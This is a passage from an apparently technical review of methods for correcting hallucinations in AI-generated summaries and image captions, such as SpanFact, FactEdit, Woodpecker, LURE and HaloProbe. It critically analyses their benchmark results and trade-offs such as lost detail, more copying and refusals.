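Replacement suits errors whose correct version is in the source. *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents SpanFact, a system built from a question-answering model. The program hides a name, date or number in the summary, and the model picks the words in the article that best fill the gap. One version handles one entity at a time, and another hides them all and fills the gaps from left to right. If the model finds nothing suitable, the program restores the original word. SpanFact could correct "12 killed" to "8 killed" in a headline, but if a ferry summary invents the Isle of Skye, it can only leave the island in place or swap it for a wrong name from the article, such as Oban.

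Dong and colleagues checked the one-at-a-time version of SpanFact by hand on 508 summary sentences, 62 of which were wrong. It corrected 18 of these and introduced mistakes into 3 of the 446 correct sentences, not counting edits that only damaged fluency. This left 47 wrong sentences, reducing the error rate from 12.2% to 9.3%. SpanFact is far more conservative than the detector in the example above, fixing only 29% of the errors but spoiling fewer than 1% of the correct sentences.

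A correct replacement can also leave other errors in the sentence. One summary described a Muslim school as breaching the Equality Act "by refusing to wear headscarves". SpanFact changed "muslim" to "catholic", which matches the article, but left the nonsensical claim that the school refused to wear headscarves.

### Learning to restore corrupted summaries

To repair verbs and relations as well as names, an editor has to rewrite, and it needs pairs of faulty and correct summaries to learn from. Earlier researchers made the faulty ones by swapping names and numbers. Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing*, wanted errors closer to those that models make. Their system, FactEdit, learns in three steps:

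1. A language model learns to fill gaps in article sentences, where the missing phrase is a subject, an object or the relation between them.
2. It fills similar gaps in reference summaries, and the program keeps lower-ranked suggestions, from about fifth to fifteenth place. These are plausible but usually wrong. In a manual check of 500, over 90% were incorrect.
3. BART learns to restore the original reference from the corrupted one and the relevant passages of the article. A fifth of the examples contain no corruption, to teach it to leave good summaries alone.

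The results varied greatly with the summariser. The table shows the percentage of summaries that two detectors rated as consistent, before and after editing. One of them, DAE, checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words.

| Summaries | FactCC | DAE |
|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 75.8 → 75.5 | 74.9 → 75.7 |
| BART, XSum | 21.9 → 23.9 | 20.0 → 20.1 |
| BertS2S, XSum | 22.3 → 50.4 | 5.7 → 40.0 |
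| PtGen, CNN/DailyMail | 80.6 → 75.4 | 93.1 → 90.3 |

The average gains in the FactEdit paper's abstract, about 11 points on CNN/DailyMail and 31 on XSum, come from outputs by mostly older models. BART's summaries barely changed, and those of the copying model PtGen got worse. Balachandran and colleagues acknowledge that FactEdit often rewrites correct summaries, so they also tested it only on summaries that FactCC had flagged. BART's FactCC score on CNN/DailyMail then rose to 76.0, but they had used FactCC both to select the summaries and to score them.

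FactEdit was also weaker at correcting invented content. On BertS2S summaries from XSum, it raised the share of consistent summaries by about 13 percentage points where the error was a wrong entity or verb, but by only about 2 where the content was unverifiable. One reason may be that FactEdit learns to restore XSum reference summaries, most of which contain unsupported details. The human evaluation provides little evidence, because two annotators rated only 20 summaries and compared FactEdit's edits with those of an earlier editor instead of with the unedited text.

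### Deleting what has no support

When the article contains no correct alternative, the obvious repair is to delete the error. CompEdit, a compression method by Fabbri and colleagues, uses one model to create training examples by inserting out-of-place names into clean reference summaries. A second model learns to remove those names and leave a well-formed sentence. To correct a summary, a program marks every name or number that does not appear in the article, and the second model removes the marked words.

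Fabbri and colleagues tried this and several other editors on BART's XSum summaries. ReDRESS, the rewriter here, adapts the method Adams and colleagues used to clean hospital references. QAFactEval is a question-answering measure. The last column shows word overlap with references after the researchers removed unsupported names from them.

| Editor | Entities found in the article | QAFactEval | Grammatical | Overlap with cleaned references |
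|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 1.96 | 98.8% | 43.6 |
| SpanFact, trained on all references | 62.0% | 1.95 | 98.8% | 43.5 |
| SpanFact, trained on clean references | 74.3% | 1.98 | 98.4% | 43.5 |
| Rewriting (ReDRESS) | 75.4% | 2.17 | 98.8% | 42.8 |
| Deleting by rule | 98.7% | 2.08 | 93.3% | 44.0 |
| Compressing (CompEdit) | 80.0% | 2.12 | 98.6% | 43.6 |
| Rewriting, then compressing | 85.1% | 2.22 | 98.7% | 42.7 |

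The first column overstates how well the deleting methods work, because they remove exactly what it counts. On QAFactEval, rewriting scored higher than both of them, and rewriting followed by compression scored highest. SpanFact brought no improvement until Fabbri and colleagues trained it on clean references, which suggests that noisy references harm editors as much as they harm summarisers.

Cleaning the references can also reduce the need for an editor. When BART was trained only on clean references and used with no editor, 80.4% of the entities in its summaries appeared in the article, and its QAFactEval score was 2.16, about the same as CompEdit. But its overlap with the cleaned references was only 41.3, so editing the output seems to have preserved more of the useful content.

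In a manual check of 503 summaries by older models, rewriting followed by compression cut the number of inconsistent summaries from 62 to 30, while two earlier editing methods left 56 and 57. Almost all of the improvement came from rewriting, since only 2.5% of the edited summaries needed compression.

### Large models that check each claim

Newer pipelines replace the specially trained editor with prompted general chat models. In two well-known designs, *Chain-of-Verification* (CoVe) and RARR, a model writes questions about the summary, answers them from a body of evidence and then revises the text. RARR's prompts include six worked examples, while CoVe's have none. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested both with GPT-4o mini on 819 news summaries from SummEdits, a dataset in which many summaries have a few words altered to make them false.

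An entailment model scored each output for contradicting the correct summary and for implying it. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Evidence | CoVe, contradicts | CoVe, implies | RARR, contradicts | RARR, implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 42 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Bing search snippets | 35 | 37 | 35 | 49 |
| The original article | 18 | 43 | 19 | 47 |

The article was by far the best evidence for editing. The table has no row for unedited summaries, but *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) reports 42 and 48 for a sample of 100 from the same dataset. If that sample is typical, editing with the article more than halved the contradictions but didn't increase the number of summaries that imply the correct one. The editors may often have removed a false detail without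 restoring the true one, or weakened summaries that had been right.

Xie and Ni's own system, MECV, takes a more cautious approach:

1. Qwen-Plus, a chat model, lists up to ten checkable claims in the summary.
2. For each claim, a program gathers the first 2,000 characters of the article, introductions from Wikipedia and web search results.
3. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1.
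4. If the average is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus corrects the words at fault. The cycle repeats up to three times.

MECV left all 43 faithful summaries in the sample unchanged, but also most of the 57 false ones. The false summaries' average contradiction score fell only from 72 to 69. When Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama 3.3, the system made no edits. The voting rule helps explain this. If one judge gives a claim 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the claim stays. An invented detail that no source mentions may also survive, because nothing contradicts it. Since Wikipedia counts as evidence, MECV would also accept the Isle of Mull in the ferry summary, though the strict definition treats that detail as a hallucination.

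Xie and Ni compare MECV's factuality score of 82 with 67 for RARR using the original article, but the 67 comes from Vladika and colleagues, who scored a different set of summaries. The unedited summaries in Xie and Ni's own sample scored 81, almost as far above RARR's score as MECV's. Human ratings of 50 summaries rose more, from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, but that is hard to reconcile with so few edits. An average rise of 0.36 means 18 extra points in total, so a handful of edited summaries would each have to gain several points. MECV also takes about 60 seconds per summary.

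Some pipelines instead have one model review the text and another revise it. In the prompts from *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025), a reviewer's feedback directs a writer to remove any fact missing from the source, and to reuse more of the source's text if the answer copies too little. Such a reviewer would encourage the copying that Pham and colleagues found when they trained models with a faithfulness reward.

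### Woodpecker checks captions with vision tools

For captions, the evidence has to come from the image. Woodpecker, which Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, describe as the first system to correct visual hallucinations after generation, gets it from specialised vision models. Given the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photo with no bench, it would work like this:

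1. GPT-3.5 extracts the main objects: woman, phone and bench.
2. It writes questions about their attributes, such as what the woman is doing. A fixed template asks whether each object is present and how many there are.
3. An object detector, Grounding DINO, finds and counts the objects. A visual question-answering model, BLIP-2, answers the other questions.
4. The program turns the answers into statements, such as "There is no bench."
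5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the caption to agree with these statements and adds the coordinates of each object, so that a reader can check it.

Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on POPE with 50 images and six questions per image. These are the results for the adversarial questions, before and after correction.

| Model | Correct | Answered "yes" | Real objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.3% → 80.7% | 61.3% → 46.7% | 84.7% → 77.3% |
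| MiniGPT-4 | 55.0% → 82.3% | 36.3% → 47.7% | 41.3% → 80.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 56.3% → 81.0% | 90.3% → 48.3% | 96.7% → 79.3% |
| Otter | 66.7% → 83.0% | 74.7% → 46.3% | 91.3% → 79.3% |

The four models' scores were far apart before Woodpecker's corrections and within three points of each other afterward, so on yes-or-no questions Woodpecker mostly replaces the model's answer with the object detector's. This is a big improvement for a model that says "yes" to nearly everything, but it also changed some of LLaVA's correct "yes" answers to "no".

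On another benchmark, MME, Woodpecker raised LLaVA's score from 95 to 160 for counting and from 78 to 155 for colours, but only from 53 to 55 for positions. Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 reasons poorly about positions and that GPT-3.5 cannot work them out from coordinates. GPT-4V rated the accuracy of LLaVA's full descriptions at 7.1 out of 10 before correction and 7.8 after. Its rating for detail rose more, from 7.1 to 8.6, but the coordinates Woodpecker adds count as detail.

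Others have built on the idea. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which several models propose captions, vision tools check them, and a language model combines what passes the checks. *Omni-Woodpecker* (2026) adjusts the internal activations of models that process sound and video, rather than editing their text. It raised the score for resisting hallucination on one benchmark from 57.0% to 85.5%. Unlike Woodpecker, it needs access to the model's internals.

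### Adding missing objects to high-resolution captions

Many vision-language models shrink an image to a few hundred pixels across, so small objects disappear. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images*, use object detectors to add objects missing from a caption and remove ones that aren't in the image. GPT-4o lists the objects in the caption and suggests others that often appear with them, such as a lamp with a table. Three detectors then look for everything on the list. If none finds an object from the caption, the program removes it. If they find a suggested object with enough confidence, the captioning model describes a close-up of it. GPT-4o then rewrites the whole caption from these results, without seeing the image.

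Captioning models hallucinate because they guess which objects go together. Guessing is less risky here because each guess has to pass the detectors, although detectors can also be wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested the pipeline on 266 crowded photos in 4K resolution. The average score from a vision-language judge rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for LLaVA-1.5's captions and from 0.83 to 0.84 for Qwen2-VL's, which already handles larger images. The hallucination test is much less convincing. GPT-4o answered POPE questions from the captions alone, and its accuracy rose from about 49% to between 51% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was low because captions omit most objects. But with the original captions, GPT-4o's "yes" answers, meaning that an object was present, were correct only 45% to 47% of the time. A caption should be right about the objects it mentions more than half the time, so something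 seems to be wrong with the test.

### LURE marks doubtful objects and looks again

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, train a vision-language model to correct image descriptions. They found that hallucinated objects tend to be ones that often occur with other objects in the description, received a low probability from the model, or appear late in the text. To train their reviser, LURE, they use 5,000 correct descriptions altered to imitate these patterns. GPT-3.5 inserts objects that would plausibly be in the scene, and a program replaces uncertain or late objects with a placeholder meaning "I don't know". The reviser, usually a fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, learns to recover the correct description from the image and the altered text.

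When LURE edits a new description, it puts placeholders in the same kinds of position, and the reviser fills or removes them. Finding the uncertain objects requires the original model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. The table shows the percentage of descriptions with a hallucinated object. The "other models" column covers descriptions that GPT-3.5 rewrote to agree with those from several other captioning models.

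| Captioning model | Original | Greedy decoding | Rewritten from other models | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.8 | 25.1 | 41.0 | 19.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 40.0 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA | 54.0 | 50.9 | 43.0 | 27.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.2 | 55.1 | 52.0 | 18.8 |

Human annotators also ranked LURE's descriptions as the least hallucinated for all six models in the study. But mPLUG-Owl had by far the most hallucinations before editing and the fewest afterwards, which suggests that the rates after editing depend more on the reviser than on the model it corrects. The reviser may be writing much of the description itself, just as Woodpecker's detector seems to supply the answers on POPE.

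### HaloProbe removes only the suspect objects

A narrower edit gives the editor fewer chances to make the text worse. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) trains a small detector to judge each object in a caption. The program marks the suspect objects, and GPT-5 removes them, with instructions to change nothing else unless the grammar requires it.

The detector combines two estimates of the probability that an object is really in the image. The first, f, comes mainly from the captioning model's attention and confidence. The second, g, comes only from where the word appears and how often the caption repeats it:

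p(real) = f g / [f g + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

If f is 0.4 and the object is mentioned early and more than once, g might be 0.95, which gives p = 0.93. For an object mentioned once near the end, with the same f and g = 0.6, p is 0.50.

An object's position in a caption can make attention a misleading sign of whether the object is real. Attention to the image falls as a caption goes on, and hallucinated objects tend to come later. Averaged over whole captions, LLaVA-1.5 attends more to the image when it names real objects than when it names hallucinated ones, as *AdaIAT* also reported. But Zohrabi and colleagues found that, at most positions, hallucinated objects received at least as much attention as real ones.

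HaloProbe classifies 90% of objects correctly, but labeling every object real would be correct about 84% of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it catches about 60% of hallucinated objects and wrongly flags about 4% of real ones, close to the detector in the arithmetic above. Deleting what it flags should leave about 7.5% of the remaining objects hallucinated. In the mitigation test, which used other photos, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell further, from 15.2% to 5.2%. The detector may have done better on those captions, or GPT-5 may also have removed some objects that weren't flagged.

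Zohrabi and colleagues also used this detector during generation. In this version, the captioning model writes five possible continuations of 20 tokens each, and the program keeps the one with the best balance of real to suspect objects before the model writes more. The table compares each version with its own baseline on 500 MSCOCO photos. F1 here combines the accuracy of the objects mentioned with coverage of the objects in the photo.

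| Model | Editing: captions with a hallucinated object | Editing: F1 | Beam search: captions with a hallucinated object | Beam search: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% → 17.6% | 75.1 → 75.2 | 52.0% → 25.2% | 74.6 → 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% → 12.2% | 74.6 → 74.6 | 25.8% → 15.6% | 74.9 → 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% → 16.6% | 74.5 → 75.7 | 34.6% → 15.0% | 73.7 → 74.0 |

Editing removed more hallucinations than beam search for two of the three models, and it takes one extra call to a language model instead of five candidates at every step. But F1 can stay steady while coverage falls if accuracy improves. Judging from the figures for LLaVA-1.5, the share of real objects mentioned fell from roughly 67% to 62% with editing and to 64% with beam search. Deletion can only remove objects, while beam search can pick a continuation that names a different real object.

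These gains may also be specific to the benchmark. HaloProbe was trained on MSCOCO photos with labels from CHAIR, which was also used to score the results. The detector relies heavily on where and how often a caption mentions an object. Without those features, 37.4% of LLaVA-1.5's edited captions still had a hallucinated object, compared with 17.6% for the full detector. Editing may remove a real but small object at the edge of a scene because the caption mentions it only once, at the end.

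### Errors that editors introduce

Editors that rewrite freely can make a correct text wrong. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the original caption correctly described a blue race car with the number "55" on its side. The refined caption changed the number to "SS" and named the wrong car model. The close-up may have provided more detail, but the model misread it, and GPT-4o could not check the result because it was not given the photo.

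Text pipelines have similar problems. One SummEdits summary described the arrest of the founder of Ozy Media, a digital start-up. CoVe's revision reported the arrest and then added that there was "no information or news updates regarding the CEO's arrest", apparently because it had merged answers from different searches without comparing them. RARR stayed close to the original sentence and corrected "thriving" to "struggling". When 25 people rated ten summaries edited by each system, RARR averaged 0.68 out of 1 and CoVe 0.54. Vladika and colleagues attribute the difference in length and style between the systems' edits to RARR's use of worked examples of small edits.

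Poor training can have a similar effect. Balachandran and colleagues tested an older editor trained only on swapped names, numbers, dates and pronouns. After it edited BART's XSum summaries, the share that FactCC rated consistent fell from 21.9% to 7.0%. DAE showed no change, so the damage may be smaller than the FactCC result suggests, but neither detector showed an improvement.

HaloProbe and CompEdit limit the damage an editor can do by letting it change only marked words. Another safeguard is to score both versions with a second detector and keep the original if it scores better than the edited text.

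### When can a model correct itself?

Asking a model to check its summary from memory seems to achieve very little. When CoVe and RARR relied only on GPT-4o mini's own knowledge, they had contradiction scores of 42 and 40, compared with 42 for the unedited summaries in Xie and Ni's sample. This is unsurprising for news, since a model has no knowledge of stories missing from its training data. Summarisers and captioners can easily check their output against the original document or image instead, because it is still available.

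Other models' descriptions are a poor substitute for evidence when correcting a caption. In the LURE table, rewriting captions to agree with such descriptions reduced hallucination for the two worst captioners but increased it for the two best. Models with similar language priors can make the same error.

A model corrects a finished text better when it is shown where the errors might be. The clinical summariser of Seethakantha and colleagues, for example, removed most of its contradictions, though not its unsupported details, once a detector had marked suspicious terms. HaloProbe shows that some of this guidance can come from the captioning model's own attention and confidence, but only after a detector has learned from labelled photos how to interpret them.

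The best evidence for self-correction is a control experiment with LURE. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on the reviser's training data and had it describe images directly. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object rose from 26.8% to 31.0%. When a MiniGPT-4 trained on the same data instead revised MiniGPT-4's descriptions, with the doubtful objects hidden in the text and the image provided, the share fell to 19.7%. The reviser's vision model was no better than the original's, so many of the original errors must have been ones the model could avoid when it had to reconsider a particular object. Fixing errors caused by poor image recognition would still require a better vision model.

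## What is lost when hallucination is reduced?

A method can lower the hallucination rate by making the output worse in some other way. It may produce broken sentences, copy more of the source, leave out details or weaken the model on other tasks. Some early decoding methods produced obviously broken sentences. Current methods more often leave out details, which is harder to notice because the remaining text still reads well.

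### Broken sentences

Penalising uncertainty made Xiao and Wang's sentences about tables less fluent, and subtracting a language prior can do much worse. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, show this with their own method, M3ID. The second run gets no image at all. Because the image has less and less influence on LLaVA's next word as a caption gets longer, M3ID strengthens the correction with every token:

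adjusted log p(y) = log p(y | image) + (exp(λt) − 1) × [log p(y | image) − log p(y | no image)]

Here t is the token's position and λ sets how fast the correction grows. At the 50th token, the multiplier in front of the square brackets is 1.7 if λ is 0.02, and 147 if λ is 0.1. With a multiplier that large, a word such as "the", which the image hardly affects, scores lower than almost any token that the image makes more likely. M3ID therefore skips the correction when the most likely token's probability is above a threshold (0.3 in the best setting).

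These are the results for LLaVA 7B with that threshold:

| λ | Captions with a hallucinated object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8% | 53.5% |
| 0.02 | 13.6% | 55.0% |
| 0.03 | 14.7% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | 16.3% | 45.5% |

At the best strength, M3ID reduced hallucination without losing detail. At five times that strength, most of the improvement disappeared and the captions mentioned far fewer of the objects actually in the images. One caption described a dog on a leash but left out the man with it. M3ID's subtraction penalises words that are easy to predict from the text alone, and the mention of a leash made "man" easy to predict.

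Removing the threshold damaged the language of the captions. One caption placed vehicles on "opposite sides of the street street", and a stronger correction produced random tokens, some of them Cyrillic. Favero and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so we don't know how often such failures occur.

Loss of fluency is probably no longer the main drawback, at least for methods that make moderate changes to instruction-tuned models. *BLooP* (2026), a decoding method that favours pairs of words found in the source, did not reduce readability in a human evaluation. The plausibility constraint in VCD and similar methods also blocks most nonsense. But this year Jiang and colleagues got rows of underscores when they used context-aware decoding on a base model. Many papers also don't measure fluency.

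### More copying, less rewording

Summarisers can also avoid errors by copying from the article. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Faithful or Extractive?* that researchers should compare each new method with a model that copies equally much. They measured copying as the share of a summary's words that appear in the article, divided the Gigaword headlines into four groups by this share, and fine-tuned BART separately on each group. None of the four models uses any technique against hallucination, so their results form a control curve that shows the faithfulness to expect at each level of copying.

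Three crowd workers judged each of 200 headlines per system. The last column below gives the control's score, estimated by linear interpolation between the four control models. In one system, the DAE detector selects which reference words the model learns from.

| System | Words from the article | Judged faithful | Control at equal copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copied references | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
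| Control, second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Control, third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Control, most copied references | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training on words DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation scored almost four points higher than ordinary training, but no higher than a control that copied as much. The same was true of training with DAE, although it beat the control on a second dataset, which contained how-to instructions. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from these methods came from copying.

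Their Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. Going by the control curve, loss truncation's extra copying accounts for only about 0.6 points of its gain. The rest came from reaching the curve, since ordinary training was nearly four points below it. The control models may have an unfair advantage, because references made mostly of article words probably contain fewer unsupported details, so choosing them also filters the data. Even so, the comparison shows that a developer could have matched loss truncation just by choosing suitable references.

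The selector in the last row is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes a headline from each of the four control models and picks the least copied one that a detector, trained on the crowd workers' judgments, accepts. Its headlines copied much less than those from ordinary training and were about as faithful. Using the human judgments instead of the detector to choose headlines raised faithfulness to 98%, with only 64% of words coming from the article. The 98% is too high, because the same judgments were used to choose and score the headlines. But the result suggests that at least one of the four headlines is usually both faithful and reworded, and that the difficulty is recognising it.

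Large language models show a similar trade-off. With Llama on CNN/DailyMail, *BLooP* reduced the share of the reference summaries' new words (those absent from the article) that also appeared in the generated summaries from 4.0% to 2.0%. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared eight prompting strategies for GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt and three reasoning models, using 100 documents from each of eight datasets. The strategies that reworded most had the lowest scores from the SummaC detector. The reasoning models copied relatively more and scored higher.

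Detector bias may explain part of this, as Ladhak and colleagues found that three detectors gave higher scores to models that copied more. But people also rated GPT-5 as the most faithful of five systems, at 4.42 out of 5. The lowest, at 3.98, was a method that extracts key sentences and then uses them to help write a summary. GPT-5 was also much more complete (4.48 against 2.77) and much less concise (3.17 against 4.42), so its readers got longer summaries instead of less detail.

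More reasoning does not seem to be the explanation. GPT-5's faithfulness scores fell as Yuan and Zhang increased its reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they could also switch reasoning off. On scientific papers, its AlignScore was 0.88 without reasoning, 0.98 with a little and 0.75 with more, and other datasets gave different patterns. Vectara's leaderboard does not compare the same model with and without reasoning, and these mixed results give no simple answer to whether reasoning causes hallucination.

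Hallucination can also be reduced without more copying. The Authored-Sentence Credit of Pham and colleagues, which rewards only sentences that a model writes itself, reduced copied text from 38% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five datasets. Over the same datasets, the share of the model's own sentences that the passages did not support fell from 17.9% to 10.9%.

### Fewer objects, fewer errors

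Suppose an image contains ten objects. One caption names eight objects, two of which are not in the image. A cautious caption names four, all correct.

| Measure | Detailed caption | Cautious caption |
|---|---|---|
| Named objects that are hallucinated | 2/8 = 25% | 0/4 = 0% |
| Real objects named | 6/10 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The cautious caption has a hallucination rate of zero, but the detailed one has a higher F1 score. The cautious caption also doesn't require a better vision model. If the first four objects in the detailed caption were all correct, the same model could have produced the cautious one by stopping early.

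In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues tested whether decoding methods make this trade. They applied six methods to three seven-billion-parameter vision-language models. Besides VCD and M3ID, these were AGLA and CAAC, which adjust how the model uses or attends to parts of the image, and CEI and AFTER, which change the model's internal activations. Each cell below gives the percentage of 500 captions that contain a hallucinated object, followed by object recall, which is the percentage of real objects mentioned.

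| Decoding | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

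For LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination had a correlation of 0.73 with recall and, on the AMBER benchmark, 0.70 with coverage. Each correlation uses only seven points, one per table row, and neither is significant at the 5% level. For the other two models, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.79 on the captions above, and 0.77 and 0.20 on AMBER. The pattern is fairly consistent, but InstructBLIP on AMBER is a clear exception.

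Fazli and colleagues note that CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination on LLaVA-NeXT while keeping recall. The reductions were only about three points, which could be due to chance with 500 captions, and on the other two models both methods lost between three and eleven points of recall. CAAC did best on AMBER with LLaVA-1.5, where the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 31.3% to 23.0% and coverage barely changed (48.7% to 48.3%). That looks like a real improvement, although Fazli and a co-author helped to develop CAAC and CEI. AFTER improved both measures slightly on the same test, but part of AFTER had been trained on AMBER.

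The comparison may have been unfair to some of the methods. Fazli and colleagues used default settings without tuning them for each model. They set M3ID's λ to 0.2, which is ten times the best value Favero and colleagues found, if λ means the same thing in their software. For some models, AGLA used random sampling while the baseline used greedy decoding. Fazli and colleagues also caution that they tested only small models, did not examine errors in attributes or relations, and can't explain why each method behaves as it does.

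### How much of a gain is early stopping?

A method that lowers recall may still make fewer errors than the original model would at the same recall. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tests this for four public versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B after preference training. One of them, CHAIR-DPO, was trained to prefer outputs with better CHAIR scores.

Lee compares the hallucination rates of the original and trained models when both mention the same share of real objects. To match that share, Lee adds a constant to the logit of the original model's end-of-text token and raises it as needed. A larger constant makes the model stop earlier, so its captions are shorter and mention fewer objects.

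| Training | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | Object recall | Words | Gain reproduced by stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | too uncertain to tell |

RLAIF-V reduced the hallucination rate by 11.0 points. Stopping the original model early, without training, reduced it by 6.7 points, which leaves 4.3 points of real improvement. On a second set of 500 photos, early stopping reproduced 58%, 61% and 74% of the gains of the first three models.

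Stopping early does not fully explain the trained models' lost recall. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's but name about one fewer object on average. When Lee made the first three models write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, because nearly all the added text repeated objects they had already named.

Object recall is a better guide than output length to whether a gain is real, but researchers often rely on length. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) reports that its method leaves output length about the same, and concludes that the reduction in hallucination does not come from truncated responses. RLAIF-V would also pass that test. Lee compared captions of equal length and could attribute at most 24% of any model's gain to early stopping.

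Restoring the lost detail also brings back errors. Lee took objects that the original model had named with high confidence and added them to the trained models' captions. For CHAIR-DPO, this raised recall from 64.6% to 79.5%, but the share of distinct objects that were hallucinated rose from 7.6% to 25.0%, almost as high as the original model's 26.9%. RLAIF-V kept more of its advantage, with a hallucinated share of 21.6%.

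Shortening has the same effect on text. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) found that a length limit cut the share of unfaithful summaries by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.0% to 5.6%. The shorter length alone could explain this drop, since going from five sentences to three would reduce 9.0% to 5.5% if errors were equally likely in every sentence. But the same limit raised the rate for another model, Jais-70B, from 15.7% to 18.2%.

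### Refusing and hedging

Refusing to answer is the most extreme way to leave things out. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a faithfulness reward while keeping it close to the original model, the error rate in its own sentences fell from 7.0% to 3.1%, but it refused 44% of questions, up from 5%. Across their models and datasets, two language-model judges did not prefer the trained models' answers to those of the original models.

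*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many correct answers are lost when a model refuses whenever it is unsure. The simulated model answers factual questions from memory and gets 25% wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. Reducing its error rate to 5% would still mean discarding 52% of its correct answers, leaving 36 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 75.

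Calibration doesn't prevent this loss because it only describes averages. A model that got 75% of its answers right and gave every answer a confidence of 75% would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't show which answers were wrong. In the simulation, a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one 71% of the time. Even if that figure were 85%, the top of the usual range in published studies, the model would have to discard about 28% of its correct answers.

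Yona and colleagues propose hedging instead, where the model gives a doubtful answer but marks it as uncertain. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations. The hedges have to reflect the model's uncertainty about each particular answer, since readers can't tell which answers are doubtful if all of them are hedged. One objection is that people prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that in longer texts a model can mark a single date or line of code as doubtful and still state the rest decisively.

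Summaries and captions are different because the reader wants to know what the input contains. "The ferry may serve the Isle of Mull" is still a hallucination under the strict definition, and CHAIR would also count the bench in "possibly a bench". Hedging is more useful when the input itself is unclear. If a sign is blurred, for example, the caption can tell the reader which part is hard to make out.

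### Perception and reasoning

Fazli and colleagues also tested whether the six decoding methods affect other abilities, using MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require looking at an image, with 250 in each of six categories. Scores on fine-grained perception, which includes tasks such as counting people in a group, fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method. The average change was a loss of about 1.5 percentage points.

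They report that the methods overwhelmingly hurt reasoning, especially in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Their table is more mixed, with 14 scores falling, eight rising and two staying the same across those two models and the two reasoning categories. The largest fall was 11.6 points, for InstructBLIP with CEI on logical reasoning, but they make 108 such comparisons, so chance alone could produce a few large changes.

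The test also can't show much loss in these models, because they barely have the abilities it measures. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. With ordinary decoding, LLaVA-1.5 scored 27.2% on fine-grained perception and 19.6% on mathematics. Still, perception did not improve when hallucination on captions fell, though we might expect it to if the methods had improved how the models use the image.

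Lee found that preference training did not significantly change MMStar accuracy for any of the four trained models. However, RLAIF-V lost 3.4 to 5.6 points on POPE. Making the original model answer "yes" as often as RLAIF-V did reproduced that loss almost exactly, so RLAIF-V seems to have become more likely to say an object is absent, including when it is present.

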